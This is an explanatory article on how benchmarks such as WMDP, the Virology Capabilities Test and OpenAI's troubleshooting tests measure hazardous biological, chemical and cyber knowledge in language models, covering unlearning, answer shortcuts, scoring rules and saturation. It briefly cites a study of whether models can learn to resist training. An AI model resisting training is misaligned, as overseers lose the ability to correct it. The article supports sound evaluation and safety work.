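# Measuring hazardous knowledge in language models and the saturation of its benchmarks

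## What the tests measure and how their scores are read

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal of published science. Some of this is hazardous knowledge, which could materially help someone cause mass harm. Most hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. For example, a vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses grow, and a network engineer needs to know how intruders get in. Model developers, government institutes and independent research groups test how much hazardous knowledge a model has and how much the model could help someone act on it, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

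The tests range from multiple-choice quizzes, which a computer marks in minutes, to laboratory trials with human volunteers, which take months. Much of the argument in the field is about how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones.

### Why developers and governments run the tests

A developer with a new model has to decide whether to release it and what safeguards to add, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes how several companies made that decision in 2025. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 gave no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's level of concern for weapons. The company added stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence.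 OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with their models. In these cases the developers acted because their tests could not rule out danger, which is a much lower bar than proof of danger.

Governments and outside researchers also want the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argues that published results help outsiders avoid too much or too little caution and give them time to prepare defences. The paper argues that this matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers usually cannot withdraw them after release.

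Researchers also use the tests to check whether unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model, has worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published a set of multiple-choice questions partly for this purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a recent example, altered two small models and looked for lower accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It also checked whether accuracy stayed the same on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, because a method that lowered both scores would merely have damaged the model.

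### Why the tests use proxies

To test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, evaluators use proxies, which stand in for the dangerous ability and are safer or easier to measure. Having people make a real weapon would be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues point out that running such a study, or even publishing its results, might break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. In a laboratory study, the proxy may be a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine.

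Written questions also need proxies, because a complete exam on making weapons, published with its answer key, would serve as a manual. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions about knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is a component of it. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, advises in its *Issue Brief* on reporting biological tests that developers publish one sample question and black out hazardous details such as the name of the virus. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement alongside the results. Without some such arrangement, outsiders have to trust that the proxies resemble the hazardous knowledge they stand in for.

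Even people with access to the questions are uncertain how closely test scores reflect hazardous ability in practice. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta model, covers private tests built on workflows that lead to harmful agents or to "intentional proxies of those agents". It lists among its limitations that the tests do not cover every ability that could matter in practice.

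In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose checking a proxy by mapping tasks according to their similarity and showing that performance on the proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks. As a minimum, they suggest that the proxy account for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. This would improve on intuition, but the nearby tasks must also be harmless, so nobody can directly test the inference from them to the dangerous task.

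### From a recalled fact to a physical result

There are several steps between knowing something and getting it to work. As a harmless example, suppose a bakers' guild wants to know whether a language model could enable a complete beginner to bake sourdough bread good enough to sell.

| Step | In the guild's example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | The model picks the flour with the most protein | Multiple-choice questions |
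| Solving a practical problem | The model works out from a description why a loaf came out flat | Troubleshooting questions, marked against a key or rubric |
| Completing a workflow on a computer | The model scales a recipe to 300 loaves, checks the stock list and places the flour order | A test with software tools, marked on the finished order |
| Helping a person | A beginner writes a better baking plan with the model than with cookbooks and the web | A trial that compares two groups of beginners on written work |
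| Achieving a physical result | The beginner takes a good loaf out of the oven | The same comparison in a working kitchen |

The question sets in the top two rows are static tests, in which the model answers a fixed set of questions once each and is marked against a key or rubric. The flour order is an agentic test, in which the model uses tools over many steps and the evaluator marks the result. The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same distinction when it classifies biological tests, separating knowing how to carry out a step from carrying it out independently.

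Some evaluators also hold red-team exercises, in which specialists play the attacker and question a model freely. These can reveal dangers that no fixed list of questions covers. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such exercises usually stop once the model has produced something harmful, so they don't show whether anyone could have used it or found it just as easily with a search engine.

Going down the table, each type of test adds new ways for a model to fail. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that real projects present open-ended problems with no options. In a workflow, the model must also notice and recover from its own mistakes.

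*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives a rough measure, from a harmless field, of how far knowledge carries over to workflows. It compares 20 models' scores on static knowledge tests with their success as agents in a simulated retail business. The rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 would mean that both kinds of test ranked the models identically and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. Models that knew more tended to be better agents, but many ranked differently on the two kinds of test. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 models and one retail simulation, and it can't be assumed to hold for biology.

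The fourth step shifts the focus from the model to the person using it. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance with a model over their performance with other resources alone. The comparison group must have books and web access, since otherwise the study would measure the value of having any information at all. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions: people without the model, people with it, and the model by itself. Comparing the last two shows whether people contributed anything or simply passed on the model's answers.

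They express uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If 20% of beginners bake a saleable loaf with cookbooks and the web, and 50% do so with the model, U is 2.5. The ratio depends heavily on the success rate without the model. If that rate were 50%, U could not exceed 2. If it were zero, a single success with the model would make U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that people have gained an ability they did not have before.

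Laboratory work involves difficulties that written tests leave out. One is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Some of it is somatic, meaning that it can be learned only by doing, as bakers learn to feel when dough is ready. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) find that text-based tests largely miss somatic knowledge and barely address the problem of getting access to a suitable laboratory. Sceptics of the danger rely on both points. Ho and Berg give them some weight, but reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank somatic skill far above the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge is not somatic. For example, a baker may be able to explain in a sentence why a loaf came out flat, even if no cookbook gives the reason.

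Physical trials provide the most direct evidence on this disagreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the consortium and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit working on pandemic prevention, funded a trial in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet. Ho and Berg observe that such a trial may exaggerate the danger by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, or understate it by giving volunteers less time than a determined attacker would take.

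### What goes into a score

A model's score on a test depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out its best performance. The same model might do poorly when it must answer at once and much better when it can work through the problem and use a calculator. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to raise it. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside groups got more hacking ability out of certain models than pre-release tests had found, by building better software around them.

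Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or search results, pushes scores the other way. The guild would risk it by copying questions from an old baking exam available online. Reusing test material is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that about 43% reused material from earlier ones.

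Evaluators interpret a score by comparing it with a reference point, such as an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. Specialists in the exact topic who have an afternoon and reference books will set a higher baseline than specialists in a neighboring field who answer from memory. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers sometimes report a model as above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were.

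Evaluators may also choose an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have a capability of concern. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices with a science degree score 60%. They would take a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, but a higher score as only weak evidence that it has it, and a reason to test further. This is because the test is easier than the job, so a model that could do the job would very likely pass, but so could many models that couldn't.

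*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting thresholds while designing a test, to avoid arguments over them during the evaluation. However, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic's newer safety policy, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed one of its capability levels.

All of this depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues examine it by separating four things. For the guild, the phenomenon is the ability to bake, the task is a hundred quiz questions, the metric is the share answered correctly, and the claim is that the model can bake. Even if the marking is flawless, the claim may be unfounded because the quiz didn't require any baking. Only 53% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with evidence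 of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tries to keep its claims narrow by aiming each test at one specific capability and combining several tests to cover a route to harm.

### Saturated, better than experts, dangerous

Reports on these tests often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that a test is saturated, that a model beats experts on it, and that the model is dangerous.

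A test is saturated when models' scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum may be below 100% because answer keys contain errors. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated only if the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the five best models all scored about 55% on a test with a sound answer key, the paper would call the test stagnated, and a better model might still score higher.

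A model beats experts when it scores above their average, however close that score is to the test's maximum. If professional bakers average 40% and three models score 55%, 70% and 85%, all three have beaten the experts, and the test still separates the models. If bakers and models all score 98% on a very easy quiz, the quiz is saturated even though no model has beaten the bakers.

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what people could do with it, given its safeguards and the materials they can obtain. Written tests help answer this mainly when scores are low. Ho and Berg take a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call a high one "highly ambiguous". One reason, which Li and colleagues gave when they published WMDP, is that a model may have the separate pieces of knowledge but be unable to reason through the sequence of steps needed to combine them.

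It would be just as wrong to be reassured when a score stops rising. Two models that both score 97% on a test may differ greatly in how well they coach a beginner, and the test has too few hard questions left to show the difference.

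## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a widely used public test of hazardous knowledge. When Li and colleagues announced it in March 2024, it had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a data company, brought together academics and technical consultants to write the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

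Li and colleagues built the test because existing tests were mostly private, so outside researchers had no shared way of telling whether a safeguard worked. The private tests also covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score gave little assurance about other routes.

### Questions next to the hazard

The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through. In biology the stages run from choosing an agent to releasing it, and in chemistry from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon. In cybersecurity they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. The writers then composed questions that an attacker might face at these stages.

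Some stages have far more questions than others, so they count for much more in a model's overall score. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,455 concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest part of many attacks. Only 21 concern gathering information about a target. In biology, the writers deliberately limited what they included about releasing an agent.

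The questions cover only precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Suppose a bakers' guild wants to test whether a model knows a secret prize recipe without printing the recipe in the exam. It could ask how to keep a sourdough starter alive, which a baker must know before attempting the recipe (a precursor). It could also ask about a similar loaf whose recipe is public (a neighbour), or about the glaze on the crust (a component).

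At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists examined every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped the team check the whole set against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions in this way and kept them as a private set.

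Li and colleagues used the private questions to check the public ones as a proxy. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after trying to remove hazardous knowledge from them. Each time, a model's accuracy was similar on both sets. This is some evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, though it comes from only two models. The private questions also have the same format as the public ones and were written through the same process, so any weakness in the format would probably affect both sets.

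The version now in public use is smaller than the one announced. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to resist training, reports that this version has 3,668 questions.

| Subject | Questions at announcement | Questions in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

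### A test for unlearning

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method of their own with WMDP. They first called it CUT, and it later became known as RMU. It retrains a model to minimise a combined loss,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

Both terms depend on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The first term is small when the model's activations on hazardous text resemble those of a model told it is a novice in the subject. The second is small when its activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, stay close to their original values. The factor α sets the balance between forgetting and retaining.

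The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is about the score expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by only 1.5 points. However, its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the model also lost introductory knowledge that a medical student would need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify such losses.

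An unlearning study tests a model before and after unlearning. It needs questions that an ordinary model answers well above chance, so that the score has room to fall. Fairly easy questions about published facts are suitable, since a model that can no longer answer them has probably lost much of its knowledge of the topic. WMDP still works for this purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it to compare a new unlearning method with RMU, and one of the two models tested was again Zephyr-7B.

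Assessing the risk of a leading model requires questions hard enough to separate strong models from one another, and a comparison with human specialists. Li and colleagues report no expert baseline, so we can't tell from their results whether a score of 80% is better or worse than a virologist's. They acknowledge that many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably seen in training. A model that has memorised a sentence may therefore do as well as one that understands the idea. The questions also don't test whether a model would give the information in a useful form to someone planning an attack.

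Li and colleagues suggested a modest role for WMDP in risk assessment, in which a score above some threshold could mark a model for closer examination by experts. Some companies have planned to use it in a similar way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which lists the WMDP biology questions among its preliminary tests. The later, more demanding tests include comparisons with experts and trials in which people do safe laboratory work with and without a model. A preliminary test saves effort only if it lets some models skip the later tests, but leading models have scored highly on the biology questions from the beginning.

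### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The 2026 scores below come from model cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company reports WMDP results for that model in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and for the next version in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Model | Year of result | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
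|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | 65.5% | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Yi-34B | 2024 | 76.3% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 4.6, the biology score rose by about 8 points and the cybersecurity score by about 38. Biology had much less room to rise, since GPT-4 already answered four in five of its questions correctly. Some of the increase may come from differences in how answers were elicited. Li and colleagues took the letter to which a model assigned the highest probability of the four, without letting it reason first, whereas SpaceXAI ran its models at a setting that allows extended reasoning. The 2024 scores also come from the larger version of the test.

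Small differences between the two Grok models mean little. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much luck in the choice of questions could move it, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a 90% score on 1,273 questions is about 0.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.2 points. Grok 4.6 scored 0.9 points lower than Grok 4.5 in biology, or about eleven questions, and two points lower in chemistry, or about eight questions. Both differences are within the range of chance, so they don't show that Grok 4.6 has less knowledge. Its score in cybersecurity was 6.9 points higher, or about 137 questions, which is far outside that range. In 2026, then, the cybersecurity questions still separated these two models, unlike the biology questions. Grok 4.6 has more room to improve on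 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which it scored 67.4%.

SpaceXAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, so they did not lower the scores. It still judged that both models' dual-use knowledge fell below its safety thresholds, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". A score of 90% is compatible with that judgement, but the biology and chemistry sections of the two cards do not include the score that would have crossed a threshold, so readers can't tell how much the WMDP results influenced the judgement.

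### Answering without the question

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by noticing patterns in the options. For instance, the right answer may be longer than the wrong ones because exam writers add qualifications to keep it strictly true. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest option on every WMDP biology question scores 46%, nearly twice what random guessing would.

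O'Brien and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looked for such patterns because they wanted to know whether filtering dual-use biology out of the training text had left their models ignorant of it. They trained the models from scratch on the filtered text. If the models could pass the test by spotting cues, their scores would hide the effect of the filtering.

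Three larger models received the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right answer 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Contamination is unlikely to explain the highest score, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would produce about 20 such questions (1,273 ÷ 4³). If the models' successes were independent of one another, the success rates above would produce about 180. The cues therefore seem to cluster in particular questions, so dropping those questions can remove many of the cues. O'Brien and colleagues called the 405 "shortcut" questions and the other 868 the robust subset.

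They also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model never sees the options side by side. For each of the four answers, software computes

score = log P(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer,

where P is the probability that the model would continue the question with exactly that text. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length matters because a long text is less probable than a short one, even when it is correct. The team left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

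| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers every score by 8 to 10 points but leaves the models in the same order. The cloze format lowers scores by 16 to 26 points and changes the order, with Tulu-3 overtaking Llama 3.1 and Gemma-3 losing its eight-point lead over O'Brien and colleagues' own model. Cloze scores are not necessarily more accurate than multiple-choice scores, which can overstate knowledge. They can understate it, because a model may give a low probability to an unusual wording of a fact it has learned.

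The shortcut questions seem to require some biology. The more strictly filtered of the team's two main models scored 49.1% on them, compared with 73.3% for the unfiltered model. This 24-point drop is much larger than the 8.5-point drop on the robust subset. If the cues were only length and style, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference. A likely explanation is that a model with some knowledge can often recognise the one option that states a true fact, even without the question. Some of these questions may also be easy.

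A failed experiment gives better evidence that scores can rise without the model knowing more. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite scientific papers on biological threats to contain false information, then trained some of their filtered models on the altered papers. They expected scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, even though it contained little correct biology.

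The format can also affect which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze questions. To check that the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 practice documents. Both improved by about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them remained.

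Cues in the options are a much weaker explanation for scores near 90%. Even if Grok 4.6 answered all 405 shortcut questions correctly, it would still have to answer about 741 of the other 868, or 85%, correctly to score 90% overall. Those questions may contain weaker cues, but these can't help a model much if it lacks the knowledge. The published figures imply that the three models given only the options scored between 27% and 34% on the robust subset, although the team's selection method lowers those scores.

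WMDP measures what a model remembers, so a model with a low score might still be able to use hazardous information that it finds through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool would probably provide limited help, since a person could use the same tool without the model.

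### Open-ended questions from a threat framework

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, which uses 1,010 open-ended prompts instead of multiple-choice questions. Its designers divided a biological attack into nine categories, then divided each category into elements, tasks and individual queries. Some categories cover planning and logistics, because an attacker's difficulties are not all biological. Each prompt matches a place in this hierarchy, so evaluators can see at which stages a model gives the most help.

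B3's designers kept only prompts that a person could not easily answer with an ordinary search engine, a filter that WMDP lacks. B3 also names bacteria with a history as weapons, while other tests substitute safer species. Ackerman and colleagues argue that substitutes can mislead, because the public literature on a notorious agent differs from that on a common laboratory species, and a model may have learned one better than the other. B3 has no answer key, so naming the agents is less risky than it would be in WMDP, and developers can't train a model on the answers, accidentally or deliberately.

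Without an answer key, people have to mark the responses. In the pilot, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 responses from one open model on five scales: accuracy, completeness, danger to the public, novelty, and how likely a user would be to accept the response without looking further. Ackerman and colleagues do not name the model because it refused so few of the prompts, about 8%. The team had taken steps to keep refusals low so that there would be more responses to mark.

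On scales from 0 to 10, the responses averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. A completeness rating of 4 means that a response has some of the relevant steps but is unlikely to be enough to carry out the task. About 10% of the responses scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 1% scored at least 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

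The gap between accuracy and completeness illustrates how a model could score highly on WMDP and still be of limited use to an attacker. Each multiple-choice question tests accuracy about one point and gives no credit for supplying the remaining steps. The comparison is only suggestive, because Ackerman and colleagues do not report a WMDP score for their model.

Ackerman and colleagues' conclusion about risk depends on expert opinion. Nobody attempted a task with the model's help, so the pilot did not measure uplift directly. They inferred uplift because search engines could not easily answer the prompts and the experts rated some of the responses highly. They also discarded any rating far from the median for the same response. This changed the medians by less than 2% but hides how much the experts disagreed.

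Ackerman and colleagues also published inconsistent figures for their looser measure, which counts a response if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete. They give it as 47.6% overall at the lower threshold, but their figures for the nine categories range from 76% to 94%, and an average can't be lower than all the values it combines. The stricter measure's figures are consistent, with a range of 0% to 16% across the categories and 10% overall.

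Expert marking makes B3 slower and more expensive to run than WMDP, though Ackerman and colleagues estimate that it takes far fewer resources than a red-team exercise. Because the pilot covered only one model, it did not show whether the ratings would distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

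## Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments often fail, and much of a scientist's skill is working out why. Textbooks describe how a procedure should go, but cover few of the ways it can go wrong. A model could therefore correctly answer most of the questions in WMDP, which tests published facts, and still be little help to a beginner whose experiment has failed.

In a troubleshooting test, each question describes an experiment that failed or gave a puzzling result, and the model has to find the cause or choose the next step. OpenAI uses four such tests in biology because it hypothesizes that learning practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A model that can troubleshoot might remove part of that obstacle.

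Tests of AI for ordinary biology research have also moved closer to how scientists work. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses requests scientists sent to an AI agent, describes a generation of such tests. One is LAB-Bench (2024), a collection of tasks on reading papers, manipulating sequences, interpreting figures and understanding protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

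SecureBio published the best-known troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in 2025. Götting and colleagues describe it in a research paper, and SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team made it. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, some of them at a scientific conference. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work.

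Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. The team also gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped any they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. They cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. The team left out general methods of molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology it judged too hazardous. SecureBio stresses that VCT does not measure hazard as such, since researchers use all of its methods every day for beneficial work.

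For the expert baseline, 36 virologists with internet access answered questions matched to the specialities they had named, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It did better than 94% of the experts when SecureBio compared it with each one on the questions that expert had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked at the 81st percentile of the experts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and ranked at the 75th.

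Tests of older models showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro already outperformed the median expert when it was released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone had a test that could show this. By April 2026, SecureBio had found two models that outperformed every expert in the baseline, first Gemini 3.1 Pro and then a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Specialists answering VCT questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%, which looks surprisingly low. SecureBio's explanation is that each reference answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and a single virologist often disagrees with that consensus. Models have learned from the writing of the whole field, so they may be better at predicting what a group of experts would agree on. If this is right, a model that beats the experts on VCT is doing better than virologists who work alone. That is a lower standard than doing better than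 a laboratory where colleagues examine a failed experiment together. In SecureBio's account, the writer recalls solving such problems with colleagues as a doctoral student.

The scoring rule is another reason for the low average.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In the format SecureBio recommends, four to ten statements follow each question, and the model has to select all the true ones. For example, a question about baking might describe a flat, pale loaf and list six statements, such as "the starter was too cold" and "the oven was too hot". A model that judges five of them correctly and one wrongly gets no credit.

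*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, gives the rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ].

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

The rule makes guessing almost useless. A candidate who marks each of n statements true or false at random has a 1/2ⁿ chance of getting them all right. This is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten, compared with 25% for a question on WMDP. A model also gains less from cues such as the longest option on a multiple-response question, because the number of true statements can vary.

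The rule also lowers the score of a model that is usually right about individual statements. If the model judges each statement correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it passes a question with n statements with probability qⁿ.

| Accuracy on single statements | Passes with 4 statements | Passes with 6 statements | Passes with 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
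| 80% | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 94% | 90% |

A model that judges 90% of statements correctly therefore gets a six-statement question right only 53% of the time. By the same calculation, a score of 55% on six-statement questions would correspond to about 91% accuracy on single statements, and the experts' 22.1% to about 78%. The model's score is two and a half times the experts', but its accuracy on single statements would be only about 13 percentage points higher.

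Because the rule magnifies differences, it can also make steady progress look sudden. An improvement from 90% to 95% accuracy on single statements raises the score on six-statement questions by about 20 points.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely to hold exactly, because a candidate who misdiagnoses the problem in an experiment will probably misjudge several statements about it. A model that fully understood 55% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 56% on six-statement questions but would judge only about 78% of single statements correctly. A total score of 55% therefore fits both this model and the one that is nearly always right about single statements. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to publish results for single statements.

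Whether all-or-nothing scoring suits laboratory troubleshooting depends on how someone would use the answer. One wrong step can ruin a procedure, which favours strict scoring. But a person who receives five good suggestions and one bad one may still be much better off, particularly if the bad one is easy to test and discard. The score then understates how useful the model is.

Evaluators don't always use this format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found SecureBio's virology questions in two formats, one with a single right answer and one with several. Scores in the two formats are not comparable. The paper also used the STREAM reporting standard of McCaslin and colleagues to measure how well the reports documented their tests. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19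 criteria for any one test, and the Claude Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23.

### Published protocols, private protocols and open answers

OpenAI runs VCT together with three other troubleshooting tests. It has set an indicative threshold for each of the four, based on how well experts did.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, which OpenAI adapted from the protocol questions in LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a commonly published protocol with a serious error introduced and describes the result. The model must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the original multiple-choice options to make the questions harder and more realistic. It then had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answer them. The threshold of 54% is the 80th-percentile score among these scientists.

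The Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published it. The questions span five stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and the troubleshooting questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure. The threshold is 80%, which OpenAI describes as a consensus expert baseline.

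TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions that require short written answers. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each protocol. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake and describes the failure that followed. Twelve other experts with PhDs answered the questions, and the threshold of 36.4% is again the score at the 80th percentile.

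The table gives results for the GPT-5.6 family, from July 2026, and for GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Astra refused more of these questions than earlier models did, so the last column shows its score with refusals counted as correct, which OpenAI treats as an upper bound.

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
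|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, did best in its generation on every test except Tacit Knowledge, where the cheaper Terra did best. Both generations passed three thresholds and missed the one for ProtocolQA. On Tacit Knowledge, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and would pass only if 16 refusals are also counted as correct.

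Astra's results are close to Sol's on the three tests with comparable figures, so they give little sign of a large change in troubleshooting ability between July and September. The small differences are hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI reports 350 VCT questions for GPT-5.6 but 322 for Astra.

An open-ended question is closer to real laboratory work, and it prevents a model from succeeding by elimination. However, a person or another model must judge whether an unexpected answer is right. A failed experiment may have several plausible remedies, and a grader with a narrow answer key may reject a good one. This could particularly affect ProtocolQA, whose questions were written for a multiple-choice format, where the right answer only had to be better than the other options. But graders used the same keys for the experts, so strict grading alone would not explain why models fall short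 of them.

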